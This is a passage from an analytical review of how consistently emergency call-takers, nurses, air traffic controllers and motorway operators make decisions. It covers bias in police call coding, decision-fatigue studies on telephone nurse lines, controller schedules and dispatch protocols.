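*Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024), a preliminary study of police calls in Columbus, Ohio, looks for this kind of shared tendency. Pandey used a language model to group calls that might involve a gun by the similarity of their written summaries, then compared calls within each group and police precinct. In domestic conflicts, call-takers and dispatchers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use the code "person with a gun" when the person involved was non-white or Hispanic. In mental health crises, the difference was 6.2 points. The code affects the police response. "Person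 with a gun" requires at least two officers, one of them trained with a shotgun or rifle, plus a sergeant and a helicopter. For "suicide attempt", the centre sends two officers, one with crisis training.

The call-takers wrote the summaries themselves, which is a weakness. If they describe the same behaviour as more threatening when the person is Black, the method puts the call in a more threatening group and misses part of the difference. If they leave out a detail that justified the stronger code, the method may find a difference where there was none. Pandey did not compare individual call-takers, so the results could reflect a tendency in nearly all of them or a strong tendency in a few. A comparison like Gillooly's would miss a tendency that all call-takers shared equally.

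### Air traffic controllers given the same conflict

Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, used a simulator to test whether controllers would make the same decision twice, which call records cannot show. Five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees who had finished basic training each met the same conflict four times within about an hour and a half. Two aircraft were flying at the same speed towards the same point at right angles, and would come too close after 104 seconds unless someone intervened. The researchers used mirror images of the scenario and mixed in other traffic so that participants would not recognise it.

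The conflict was symmetrical, so turning either aircraft worked equally well. In 50 of the 56 runs, participants first changed an aircraft's heading without changing its speed, but they differed on which aircraft to turn and whether to send it in front of the other or behind. Four participants usually sent the turned aircraft in front, seven usually sent it behind, and three did each equally often.

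Westin and colleagues conclude that every participant was consistent in at least one respect but that there was no consensus in the group. However, their standard for consistency was low. They looked for several kinds of pattern and counted a participant as consistent if any one of them appeared in at least three of the four runs. Someone choosing between "in front" and "behind" by coin toss would meet that standard 10 times out of 16, so about nine of the 14 participants would have met it by chance on this choice, compared with the 11 who did. Six participants made the same choice all four times, when coin-tossing would produce about two, and this is stronger evidence of real habits.

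A rough estimate from the counts is that about two thirds of the variance in choosing "in front" or "behind" was occasion noise, meaning that the same person chose differently on different occasions. The remaining third came from stable differences between people. These could be level noise, if some controllers prefer "in front" in any conflict, or pattern noise, if they prefer it only when aircraft meet at right angles. Separating the two would require testing controllers on several different conflicts. With 14 participants the proportions are very uncertain. A conflict with one clearly best solution would probably have produced less occasion noise and smaller stable differences.

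Participants were even less consistent about which aircraft to turn. Eight of the 14 picked A twice and B twice, although the mirroring may have encouraged some of this switching. However, eight participants consistently arranged for the same aircraft to pass behind the other, and for seven of them it was B. They did this sometimes by turning B behind A and sometimes by turning A in front of B. How consistent controllers appear therefore depends on whether the researcher records the instruction or its result. The result matters more for safety, but a colleague taking over the sector also needs to know which aircraft has left its course.

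The timing of the first intervention also varied, from 23 to 80 seconds into the scenario. Each participant's four intervention times fell within 15 seconds of one another for eight participants and spanned 22 to 35 seconds for the other six. About nine in ten interventions came between the appearance of a warning colour at 44 seconds and an alarm at 74 seconds. These alerts may have made the timing more alike, but no participants did the task without them for comparison.

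People's descriptions of their habits may not match what they do. When shown a picture of the conflict afterwards, four participants said they would turn A behind B, and none said they would turn B behind A. Yet 34% of all the solutions were to turn B right, behind A. In an earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues describe, controllers rejected almost a quarter of their own past solutions when the software offered them as advice.

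### Experience

The experienced controllers were somewhat more consistent with themselves than the trainees. Each of the five controllers usually made the same choice between "in front" and "behind", compared with six of the nine trainees. The trainees tended to turn whichever aircraft they had picked to the right, which took A in front of B but B behind A. The controllers mostly turned A left and B right, so that the aircraft they turned passed behind the other. They seem to have been following a rule of passing behind, while the trainees followed a rule of turning right. However, the two groups came from different centres, and eight of the nine trainees had specialised in traffic near airports rather than the high-level traffic in the test.

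In the Michigan draft, the three most alarmist call-takers all had more than ten years in the job, while those with less than five years did not differ significantly from the average. Gillooly had expected the opposite, having overreacted to callers as a newcomer. The newcomers may have been close to average because eight of the nine staff who trained recruits were too. The most alarmist veterans may have once underestimated a serious call, or may fear losing their jobs shortly before retirement. These explanations are guesses, and there were only four newcomers. Many other veterans were not alarmist, so long service alone does not seem to push people in one direction.

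Experience may therefore make an operator's habits more stable without making colleagues' decisions more alike. Vicovaro and colleagues cite research in which experienced triage nurses relied more on remembered cases and less on the protocol. Since each nurse remembers different cases, this could increase pattern noise. However, years in the job made no difference to how well the Norwegian telephone nurses matched their own earlier answers. None of these studies followed the same operators from their first months into later years, which would be the best test.

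### Professional background

In Sweden, emergency dispatchers need no medical education beyond a 14-week course, but they can ask a registered nurse for help with a call. The nurse then becomes responsible for the priority. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* compares the priorities given with and without a nurse against the ambulance crews' assessments:

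| | Dispatcher alone | Dispatcher with nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with comparable priorities | 22,345 | 1,158 |
| Crew found the patient most urgent | 45% | 33% |
| Call given the highest priority | 43% | 20% |
| Same priority as the crew | 51% | 42% |
| Priority too high | 26% | 26% |
| Priority too low | 23% | 32% |
| Most urgent patients given the highest priority | 55% | 30% |

In these figures, decisions were worse when a nurse was involved, but the two sets of calls were not alike. Dispatchers had no written criteria for when to ask for a nurse, and they may have asked mainly when the caller's account was vague, which would make the call harder for anyone. The experience of the dispatchers and nurses was also unknown.

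The nurses may still have been less cautious. Dispatchers working alone used the highest priority nearly as often as the crews judged necessary, while calls with a nurse got it much less often than the crews judged necessary. The Swedish researchers cite an earlier study of chest pain in which dispatchers with a medical background were more likely to miss life-threatening cases. They also report that dispatchers without a medical background used more ambulance resources. This would fit a difference in thresholds. Nurses who are used to seeing patients recover may need more evidence before sending an ambulance with lights and sirens, even if they understand the symptoms better.

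The study measures only accuracy, but the Swedish system would also be well suited to comparing individual nurses, because each request for help goes to the first available nurse in the country.

*Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, the study from the Tampere area of Finland, also measures only accuracy. Dispatchers and crews agreed on whether a case was urgent in 72% of dispatches. Only 29% of the cases that dispatchers treated as urgent were urgent by the crews' criteria, but 97% of those they treated as non-urgent were non-urgent.

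Agreement in Finland varied from 97% for nausea, diarrhoea and constipation to 12% for "unspecific symptoms", but the low figure does not measure differences between dispatchers. Dispatchers use this category when the caller is not with the patient or nobody can reach the patient, and the software then offers only urgent responses. Every dispatcher who chose it therefore had to send an ambulance with lights and sirens, even though 66 of the 75 patients turned out not to need one.

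Both studies may overstate how accurate dispatchers are. The Swedish crews knew what priority the dispatcher had assigned, and Gillooly's results suggest that knowing this can affect what responders report. The influence is probably weaker for ambulance crews, who measure blood pressure and breathing, than for police officers judging a tense situation. In Finland, the criteria sometimes depended on the dispatcher's choice. One counted a patient who had died as urgent if the dispatcher had ordered lights and sirens, and as non-urgent otherwise.

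### Motorway control rooms

Comparable measurements for road traffic operators are hard to find. Cercola and colleagues give no figures for the differences they describe among Italian motorway operators, and Atkins did not compare one English operator with another. Engineers and road companies may well be right that their operators are inconsistent, but they have not shown how large the differences are or whether they are widespread or limited to a few unusual operators.

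The air traffic experiment is the closest substitute. Like the controllers, a motorway operator who must open lane 1 or lane 4 for an ambulance has two workable options and might choose differently on another day. The comparison is loose because a controller's instruction moves an aircraft almost at once, while a lane closure depends on drivers obeying a sign.

A road agency could measure the differences between its own operators. Where operators rotate between shifts and stretches of road, it could compare how quickly each one sets a speed limit or closes a lane on the same stretch at the same time of day. Serious collisions are rare, so this might take years. It would be faster to show every operator the same recorded camera footage of 20 past incidents and ask what they would do, then show some of the recordings again a few months later to measure how much each operator's own decisions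 vary (occasion noise).

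## Fatigue, breaks and workload

An operator may judge the same kind of call differently at the end of a shift than at the start. One explanation is decision fatigue, which Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) define in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. In the best-known study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted parole to about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and to almost none by the end. Critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order, which could explain some or all of the pattern. Nurses on a telephone line offer a fairer test because they cannot choose who calls next. Two large studies of such nurses had conflicting results on whether breaks matter.

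### Calls since the last break

*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) is a study of 150 nurses on NHS 24, Scotland's telephone health line. Allan, Johnston and colleagues recorded two full shifts for each nurse between 2008 and 2010 and analysed 3,948 incoming calls. They counted a decision as cautious if the nurse referred the caller to another health professional within 12 hours, and 78% of decisions were cautious. They counted any gap of 15 minutes or more between calls as a break.

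The odds of a cautious referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break, which compounds to 71% over ten calls (1.055¹⁰ ≈ 1.71). The probability rises less, from an estimated 75.4% just after a break (odds of about 3.07 to 1) to 84% after ten calls (5.24 to 1), so about nine more callers in every 100 would get an urgent referral. The estimate is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 8.8% per call compounds to between 24% and 132% over ten calls. Ten calls is also an unusually long run for these nurses, who took an average of 4.35 incoming calls between breaks.

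The odds of a cautious referral rose by 20.5% for each hour since the last break. Over the average stretch of 2.14 hours without a break, the probability of such a referral rose from 75.4% to 82.0%. The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no detectable difference. Allan and colleagues therefore recommend frequent short breaks rather than shorter shifts. They had no data on what callers said, so they could not tell whether the extra referrals were mistakes.

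### A test planned in advance

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the researchers' plan before they had access to the data. They therefore could not try several definitions of fatigue and report whichever one gave the result they wanted. Two of the four researchers had earlier reported decision fatigue in surgeons, so the team did not start out sceptical of it.

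The data cover 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on Sweden's 1177 advice line in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. Nurses rated urgency from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The main tests used only a small part of these calls, chosen to make two fair comparisons:

- Between 13:00 and 17:00, nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses starting an afternoon shift. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue.
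- Some nurses took at least five calls in quick succession, had a break of 8 to 40 minutes, and then took at least five more. The researchers compared the calls before the break with those after it.

The study tested two hypotheses about tired nurses. The first was that they fall back on their personal default, the rating each nurse gives most often for a given type of complaint. The second was that they give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to be seen is safer and takes less thought than ruling out a serious illness.

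For each test, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the data if fatigue has the predicted effect, divided by their probability if it has no effect. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely with the effect, and a factor of 0.1 means they are ten times more likely without it.

| Comparison | Predicted effect of fatigue | Estimated effect | Bayes factor |
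|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift vs just started | More default ratings | Odds 7% higher | 0.015 |
| Late in shift vs just started | Higher urgency | 0.07 steps higher | 0.045 |
| Before vs after a break | More default ratings | Odds 9% lower | 0.038 |
| Before vs after a break | Higher urgency | 0.06 steps lower | 0.021 |

Even the weakest of these results, 0.045, means the data are about 22 times more likely if fatigue has no effect. Andersson and colleagues had decided in advance that results this low would count as supporting neither hypothesis.

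However, a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers consider possible. Their model allowed for effects with a standard deviation of 10 on a scale only four points long. This put so much weight on impossibly large effects that very little was left for small ones, so a small observed effect counts against the hypothesis that there is an effect. If the researchers had instead assumed effects of about 0.2 standard deviations (0.28 steps), the size the study aimed to detect, a rough calculation gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 for urgency late in the shift, which is little evidence either way. The result for urgency before breaks would still favour no effect by about 14 to 1.

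The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of long hours, but it does not rule out a small one. A rise of 0.07 steps is equivalent to rating one call in 14 a step higher, and the upper end of the interval is equivalent to one in seven.

### Why time of day misleads

In a study by Andersson and colleagues, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. Fatigue could explain the increase, but the nurses may also have been responding correctly to different patients, because people with minor complaints may wait until morning to call and family doctors' surgeries close in the evening.

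Comparing tired and fresh nurses during the same hours of the day separates the effect of fatigue from changes in the mix of callers, because both groups then face the same mix. Counting calls since the start of the shift can't separate the two, since a nurse's twentieth call also comes later in the day than the first. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* shows that many researchers have nevertheless used time of day as a measure of fatigue.

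### How much the nurses differed

In the Swedish data, urgency ratings also depended on which nurse answered the call. The intra-cluster correlation for urgency was 0.056 in the comparison of shifts and 0.063 in the comparison around breaks, so about 6% of the variance lay between nurses. Ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42 steps, so the standard deviation between nurses' averages was about 0.34 steps (1.42 × √0.056). If those averages follow a bell curve, a nurse at the 95th percentile rates calls about 1.1 steps higher than a nurse at the 5th. The estimated effect of working late in a shift was much smaller, at 0.07 steps.

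Most of this is probably level noise, because the nurses took calls from a shared queue. Some may reflect differences between the three regional services in the study. The correlation does not show which nurses were right. The other 94% of the variance includes pattern noise, occasion noise and real differences between patients.

In Scotland, the intra-cluster correlation for cautious referrals was 0.079. On the usual scale for such models, this correlation means that a nurse one standard deviation more cautious than average has about 70% higher odds of making an urgent referral, as large a difference as ten calls without a break. Nurses in smaller call centres also had almost twice the odds of those in large ones, though their patients and local services may have differed.

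### Explaining the disagreement

In both studies, hours worked since the start of a shift have little effect on the average decision, but the results for breaks differ. The Scottish change from one break to the next is about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.34. The Swedish interval for urgency, in the same units, runs from −0.10 to 0.02. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

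Part of the gap may come from what each study compared. The Scottish figure covers the whole stretch between two breaks, while the Swedish one averages several calls on each side of a break, including some that nurses took a few calls after resting. This averaging weakens the before-and-after contrast, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. If the calls before a break came, on average, only three calls later in a stretch than those after it, the Scottish rate would still predict an effect of about 0.09. Andersson and colleagues also saw no trend when they plotted ratings against each call's distance from the break.

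The test of urgency around breaks in the Swedish dataset used 3,794 calls, slightly fewer than the Scottish study, so the dataset's size does not settle the question either.

More worryingly, the Scottish result may reflect busy periods rather than tired nurses. At peak times, NHS 24 put urgent calls first and had nurses ring the less urgent callers back later. Allan and colleagues excluded these return calls because nurses knew in advance that they were probably minor. The remaining calls at busy times would therefore have been more serious than usual, and nurses also go longest without a 15-minute gap at those times. More urgent referrals late in a run could have been the right response to sicker callers. The analysis adjusted for the hour of the day, but a Saturday evening can be much busier than a Tuesday evening. The Swedish comparison around breaks is less vulnerable to this problem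 because every call in it came from a busy run.

Scottish calls were also longer, averaging 15 minutes, about twice the Swedish average, so a Scottish nurse may have been more tired after five calls. The Scottish study measured whether a decision met one threshold, referral within 12 hours. Nurses could become more likely to meet it without much change in an average over five levels, which was the Swedish measure. Both studies inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have counted paperwork or waiting at the desk as rest. That would tend to hide an effect of breaks, and could have hidden more of it in Sweden, where a gap of eight minutes counted as a break.

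Results elsewhere in healthcare are just as divided. Maier, Powell and colleagues found significant decision fatigue in 45% of the quantitative tests they reviewed. This is far more than chance alone would produce if researchers had planned and reported every test in advance, but few had. Definitions also varied between studies, which makes it easier to find an effect somewhere. The ten clinicians whom Maier, Lawrie and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Lengthy shifts and decision fatigue in out-of-hours primary care* said they noticed decision fatigue during long shifts and took steps to counter it. They may feel worse during these shifts but misjudge how much their decisions change.

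On this evidence, call centres cannot count on added breaks to make referrals more consistent, but resting tired staff may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

### The same average with more scatter

Neither study directly tested whether fatigue makes nurses less consistent. For example, a nurse might correctly give ten identical calls an urgency rating of 2 when fresh, but rate five of them 1 and the other five 3 when tired, so that half of the callers wait too long. The average would be 2 both times, so comparing averages would show no effect of fatigue, even though the variance had risen from 0 to 1.

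The Swedish test of default ratings provides some indirect evidence on whether fatigue makes ratings more scattered. If it scattered them widely, nurses would give their most common rating less often. Late in the shift, the odds of this default rating were 7% higher, and the interval extended down to a 6% fall. Before breaks, the odds were 9% lower, and the interval extended to a 23% fall. A large increase in scatter over a day shift therefore seems unlikely, but an increase between breaks remains possible.

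Fatigue could worsen decisions even if the share of default ratings stays the same, because a tired nurse might give the usual number of 4s but to the wrong callers. To detect this, researchers would need to know how the patients fared, or play the same recorded calls to nurses at the start and end of a shift.

### Sleep loss, night work and stress

The Swedish comparison of shifts covers weekday afternoons, when even the tired nurses had probably slept the night before. It provides little evidence about an operator at 4 a.m. who has been awake for 20 hours.

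Sleep loss has clearer effects on alertness than on judgement. Mathias Basner, a sleep researcher quoted in the aviation magazine Wings, expects attention to fall first, followed by slower reactions and "micro-sleeps" (lapses of a few seconds). Researchers often measure these effects with a vigilance test, in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears. This is a different skill from deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance. *Decreased psychomotor vigilance of female shift workers after working night shifts* reports worse test results after night work, and cites an experiment in which one night shift may have impaired people more than a blood alcohol level of 0.05%.

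Ambulance and fire crews on 24-hour shifts also reported the most fatigue and difficulty concentrating at 3 or 4 a.m. *Variations in Sleep, Fatigue, and Difficulty with Concentration* surveyed 388 staff at 35 American agencies by text message during 4,573 shifts, most of them 12 or 24 hours long. These staff could sometimes sleep on duty, which dispatchers usually cannot do, and the study recorded how they felt but not their decisions.

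There is less evidence on how fatigue affects choices. Andersson and colleagues cite a study in which physicians prescribed fewer painkillers on night shifts than on day shifts, which suggests that tired staff do not always choose more treatment. Allan and colleagues cite one in which hospital staff washed their hands less as a 12-hour shift went on. Handwashing is a routine that people can skip, so this study may be more relevant to whether operators ask every scripted question than to which priority they choose.

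Stress may affect choices too. In an earlier analysis of the same Scottish nurses, Allan and colleagues found that those who reported frequent slips of attention and memory were more likely to refer callers to other services. This difference between nurses could help explain level noise. But it doesn't show that the slips caused the referrals, since an anxious nurse might both notice more slips and take fewer risks. In *112 What's your emergency?*, Giaume, Daniel and colleagues (2024) examined stress and sleep disorders among dispatchers at a French emergency call centre, to prepare a programme to protect their health. Protecting their health is reason enough to act, whether or not it changes how they prioritise calls.

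Slow reactions can change operators' decisions by leaving them fewer options. An air traffic controller who notices a conflict late has fewer safe turns to choose from than one who notices it early. A drowsy motorway operator working at night may take longer to spot a stopped car on camera, and by then may have to close a lane that would have stayed open with an earlier warning. In incident records, operators who noticed a problem late would appear to have chosen differently from those who noticed it early, when the real difference was in their timing.

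### Air traffic controllers' schedules

Official inquiries into controller fatigue have focused on working hours. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, describes a common schedule called the 2-2-1, or "rattler". A controller starts at 1:30 p.m. on two days and at 7 a.m. on the next two, then returns at 11 p.m. on the fourth day for a night shift. Under the older rules, this left as little as eight hours between the last two shifts, at a time of day when sleeping is hard. Some controllers reported sleeping only three hours. Many liked the schedule anyway because it gave them more than 80 hours off afterwards.

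The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has required longer rests since January 2025. Controllers must have 10 hours off between shifts, and 12 before and after a night shift. The FAA and the controllers' union set up a group to recommend how to end the 2-2-1 schedule in 2026. In October 2026 they reached an agreement that includes new scheduling and time-tracking procedures, according to *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026).

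Fatigue rules may not change the hours controllers actually work. The FAA found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules in published schedules for 2024, and the software that most facilities used did little to prevent them. Staffing is also tight. *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), from the congressional audit office GAO, counted 13,164 controllers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, about 6% fewer than in 2015. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Report cites red flags for fatigue risk among air traffic controllers*, the controllers' union warned in 2024 that longer rests could backfire if managers filled the gaps with compulsory overtime.

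How much fatigue affects safety remains uncertain. In a NASA survey described in Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers' Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015), nearly two in ten controllers said they had made a significant error in the past year, such as letting aircraft get too close. Over half attributed their errors to fatigue, though some may have blamed it for errors they would have made anyway. The National Academies could not separate the effects of low staffing from those of tiring schedules, because outside researchers had not been able to study the FAA's incident data. Incidents in which aircraft came too close fell from 10.3 per million flights handled in 2017–2019 to 8.6 in 2023, although the 2-2-1 schedule remained common. This decline does not show that the schedule is safe, since traffic patterns and technology may also have changed.

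### Busy periods

A surge in calls can change operators' decisions even when nobody is tired. Operators may cut their questions short. They may also hold back an ambulance because few are left, which can be justified. The Swedish researchers' pilot data offer a partial test of fatigue under heavier demand. The data came from late 2019 and late 2020, partly during one of the busiest periods of the pandemic, and nurses handled about 25 calls in a typical shift, compared with 21 in the main study. The pilot data also favoured no effect of fatigue on ratings. However, the pilot compared tired nurses with fresh ones in the same busy conditions, so it does not show whether heavy demand changed both groups' decisions.

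A collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026 shows how hard it is to separate workload from fatigue after an accident. A landing passenger jet hit a fire truck late at night, and both pilots died. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, said that night shifts were a long-standing concern but that there was "no indication" of fatigue as a factor, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The two controllers on duty were early in their shift, according to Newsday (2026). They were also handling unusually heavy traffic and an emergency on another plane. According to the investigators' preliminary report, which Newsday covered in April, the truck drove through a stop signal and lacked a transponder, which would have helped the collision warning system track it. In August, the FAA found that two other controllers had left an hour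 early that night, according to ABC7 Chicago's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). More staff might have reduced the workload, but better-rested controllers would still have faced heavy traffic without a collision warning.

Since 24 November 2026, an FAA rule has required control towers that let aircraft wait on the runway before take-off clearance to have a supervisor with no other duties (Silverman, 2026, *New 'Line Up and Wait' FAA rule*). The supervisor can watch for mistakes that a busy controller misses, whether or not the controller is tired.

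## Written procedures and rule-based aids

Operators at Autostrade per l'Italia, an Italian motorway company, have a 600-page manual of procedures for major events. Cercola and colleagues, two of whom work for the company's technology subsidiary, write that the procedures are "often not fully applicable" in practice. They give no examples, but the English motorway agreement also leaves some decisions open, such as the choice of access lane for a crash in the middle lanes. A manual that long is also hard to search while traffic is approaching a blocked lane.

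Operators who find no rule that fits must use their own judgement, and their judgements may differ. Some of these differences are noise, but others reflect sensible responses to circumstances no manual could list. Observations in a Welsh control room help distinguish the two.

### The Welsh critical care hub

The ambulance control centre at Cwmbran receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. A critical care clinician and an allocator there watch the list of calls for the whole of Wales and look for the few patients who need a specialist team that can provide intensive care at the scene. They send such a team about 15 times a day, and the ordinary ambulance service responds to every case regardless. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of a researcher who spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work there and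 then recorded 22 hours of staff interactions in detail.

Wilson and colleagues divide the work into three decisions:

| Decision | What staff can see | What staff need to know | Calls that reach this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open the call | One line with a code, a place, an approximate age and a few words of text | How busy the shift is, and which vague entries could hide a severe case | All of them |
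| Whether to seek information from the scene | The call-taker's notes | Which teams are free, and how far away they are | Over half |
| Whether to send a team | The live call, or a report or video from the scene | What the crew already there can do, which hospitals have room, and when a busy team will be free | Under 2% |

Staff keep much of this local knowledge in their heads or on paper. The official record of a crew's skills and equipment is often wrong, and a hospital's capacity can change within the hour. The clinicians also work shifts with the specialist teams, so they know what to listen for. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask at once whether that is the patient. If a van has hit a cyclist, they ask how far away the cyclist landed or whether the windscreen cracked.

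The written guidance is incomplete. It mentions "immediate dispatch", in which staff send a team without seeking information from the scene, but Wilson and colleagues found no clear definition of the term in practice. How much a clinician asks before sending a team varies from call to call.

### Adaptation and inconsistency at the hub

The standard for opening a call changes with the workload. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and can reach 250 at busy ones, but the screen fits fewer than 50. Staff open more of the less serious calls when they have time. They may also look further into a borderline case near a free team but not into a similar one far from any team. When hospitals are slow to take patients from ambulances, a specialist team can get stuck at a scene with no ordinary crew to relieve it, so staff become more reluctant to send one.

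These differences are mostly useful adaptations to how much time staff have and which teams are available. Requiring staff to open the same calls at every hour would make their decisions look more consistent, but it would waste time on quiet nights or overload staff on busy days. Patients who call at busy hours are still less likely to get a specialist team, but the remedy is more staff or more teams.

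Other differences come from things unrelated to the patient's needs or the available teams. The same accident can receive different codes depending on what the caller mentions first. Some call-takers write much more informative notes than others. When both members of the pair are busy with other tasks, nobody watches the list for a few minutes to over half an hour, so they may overlook a suitable patient while a team is free.

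Clinicians told the researcher about memorable cases that had changed how they judged later ones. Such memories may help a clinician recognise a rare emergency, but they can also add pattern noise. The hub's staff regularly discuss surprising cases, which could spread the useful lessons.

Wilson and colleagues did not give the same calls to different pairs, so they cannot say how large any of these differences are. They found that pairs communicate differently. In the busiest hour of one shift, the two staff asked each other for general updates 11 times and offered four unprompted. In the busiest hour of another shift with the same allocator, the pair asked twice and offered 20. It is unknown whether this affected who got a specialist team.

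### Where an aid might fit

Wilson and colleagues recommend an aid only for the first decision, whether to open a call. It would show a simple score beside each call in the existing list. The necessary data are already in one system, clinicians could quickly check a sample of the scores, and a mistaken suggestion to open a call would waste little time. Advice on whether to send a team would need information that nobody currently enters into a computer, and entering it would take clinicians away from patients. Staff also doubted that they could question software as quickly as they question a colleague.

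The service had already tried a simpler tool, a flag that call-takers could add to calls that might interest the hub. They flagged many unsuitable cases and missed many suitable ones, and the service eventually removed the flag. The call-takers had no clinical training, so they were poorly placed to judge which cases were suitable.

A better score would be difficult to build, because 15 dispatches among 2,000 calls provide little information about which of the other calls deserved a closer look. Records of patient outcomes can also mislead, because a patient who died before the team could treat them looks the same in the records as one who never needed the team. Wilson and colleagues therefore regard the clinicians' ratings as the best available standard. A score that reproduced the average rating could reduce the noise between clinicians, but it would keep any bias they share.

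### How rule-based aids work

*The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, describes two main kinds of ambulance protocol. With the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which is common in English-speaking countries, the operator reads out scripted questions. With criteria-based dispatch, which is common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe, the operator relies on experience to conduct the interview.

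Welsh call-takers use a version of the scripted system. They choose one of 36 protocols according to the type of incident, ask its questions in order and enter the answers. The answers lead to one of several thousand codes, and local policy gives each code one of five main priority levels. Two ambulance services using the same script could therefore respond differently to the same code.

*Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues, 2016) describes the Norwegian Index for Medical Emergency Assistance, a criteria-based guideline for nurses. The nurse begins with a start page covering the location, whether the patient is conscious and what has happened, then turns to one of 36 cards. Most cards list criteria from the most urgent to the least, in red, yellow and green. The nurse starts at the top, turns each criterion into a question and stops at the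 first one that applies, which determines the response.

Traffic centres use predefined response plans in a similar way. The simplest are printed decision trees and tables in a reference guide, which the Federal Highway Administration counts as decision aids in its 2021 review. San Diego and Dallas have built more elaborate systems for corridors where several agencies run the motorway, the parallel roads and public transport. The agencies first agree on rules, such as which roads may take diverted traffic. When an incident occurs, software uses its location, its severity and current traffic conditions to choose from signal timings, sign messages and limits on traffic joining the motorway that the agencies have already approved. It can also simulate each plan and compare it with doing nothing. Operators then see a ranked list of plans, and each can approve or decline their own agency's part.

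### One call through a protocol

Suppose a woman calls to say that her husband has fallen off a low trailer and a heavy hay bale has landed on him. Wilson and colleagues describe this kind of accident as a weak point of the scripted system. If she mentions the fall first, the call-taker may choose the protocol for falls, establish that he did not fall far, and code the call as a minor fall. If she mentions the bale first, the call-taker may choose a protocol for severe injuries and reach a much more urgent code.

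The script removes some variation, because two call-takers who choose the same protocol ask the same questions in the same order, and the same answers always lead to the same code. But it cannot correct for call-takers choosing different protocols. If 80% of call-takers would choose the protocol for falls for a given call and 20% the one for severe injuries, two of them picked at random would choose the same protocol only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

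Call-takers may interpret the same answer differently. If a caller says her husband is "puffing a bit", one call-taker may record normal breathing and another difficulty breathing. A script can offer a follow-up question, but the call-taker still has to decide which of the listed answers matches her words.

Norwegian nurses have more freedom. Their card standardises the order in which they should check the criteria and the response to each, but they choose the wording and can skip lines. For example, a woman might call because a bale has fallen on her husband. The first three criteria on the card might be that the patient does not respond normally, that he has trouble breathing, and that something heavy has crushed his chest. A nurse who checks them in order reaches the third and sends an ambulance at the red level. Another nurse might assume from the woman's calm voice that her husband is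 awake and breathing well, skip to a yellow criterion about pain after a fall, and never ask where the bale landed.

Operators can also override the result, as staff in England may do until a vehicle arrives. In Wales, the hub's clinicians can listen to a call and type extra questions for the call-taker to ask. An override may correct a poor code, as it would for the man under the bale, but it reintroduces inconsistency because people differ in when they decide to use it.

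A protocol can also replace individual mistakes with a shared one. In 2009, a question about whether the patient responds replaced the question about breathing on the Norwegian start page. Ellensen and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which dispatchers missed cardiac arrests mainly because they failed to ask about breathing. Three months later, 5% of the patients whose arrests were missed were alive, compared with 14% of those whose arrests were recognised. The change did no harm if the new question identifies the same patients, but otherwise every nurse who follows the page makes the same error.

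### How closely operators follow protocols

Ellensen and colleagues listened to 299 recorded calls from seven Norwegian centres that had ended in a red or yellow response. They gave each call one point if the nurse established the location within a minute, one if the nurse established within a minute whether the patient was conscious, and one if the nurse missed at most one criterion more urgent than the one chosen. The average was 2.41 out of 3, which they report as 80% adherence, but only 54% of calls scored all three points. Nurses covered all the more urgent criteria in 64% of calls and missed two or more in 25%.

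Operators' reports of their own protocol use are a poor guide to what they do on calls. In an earlier Norwegian study that Ellensen and colleagues cite, 99% of operators said they used the Index, but recordings of calls about intoxication and impaired consciousness showed that they had clarified the patient's level of consciousness in only 64% of the calls. In the seven centres, self-reported use did not predict measured adherence. The centres' average scores ranged from 75% to 89%, a spread that could be due to chance.

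Adherence was associated with faster dispatch. The median time from answering the call to sending an ambulance was 2 minutes 17 seconds when the nurse covered all the criteria, and 3 minutes 48 seconds when the nurse missed two or more. Ellensen and colleagues conclude that failing to use the criteria as intended delays ambulances. But the comparison did not adjust for urgency, which could explain much of the difference. Nurses sent ambulances about twice as fast to red calls as to yellow ones, and red criteria are at the top of the card, with fewer lines above them to miss. The sample also excluded green responses, so it could not include cases where skipping a criterion left a dangerously ill patient without an urgent response, the most serious consequence.

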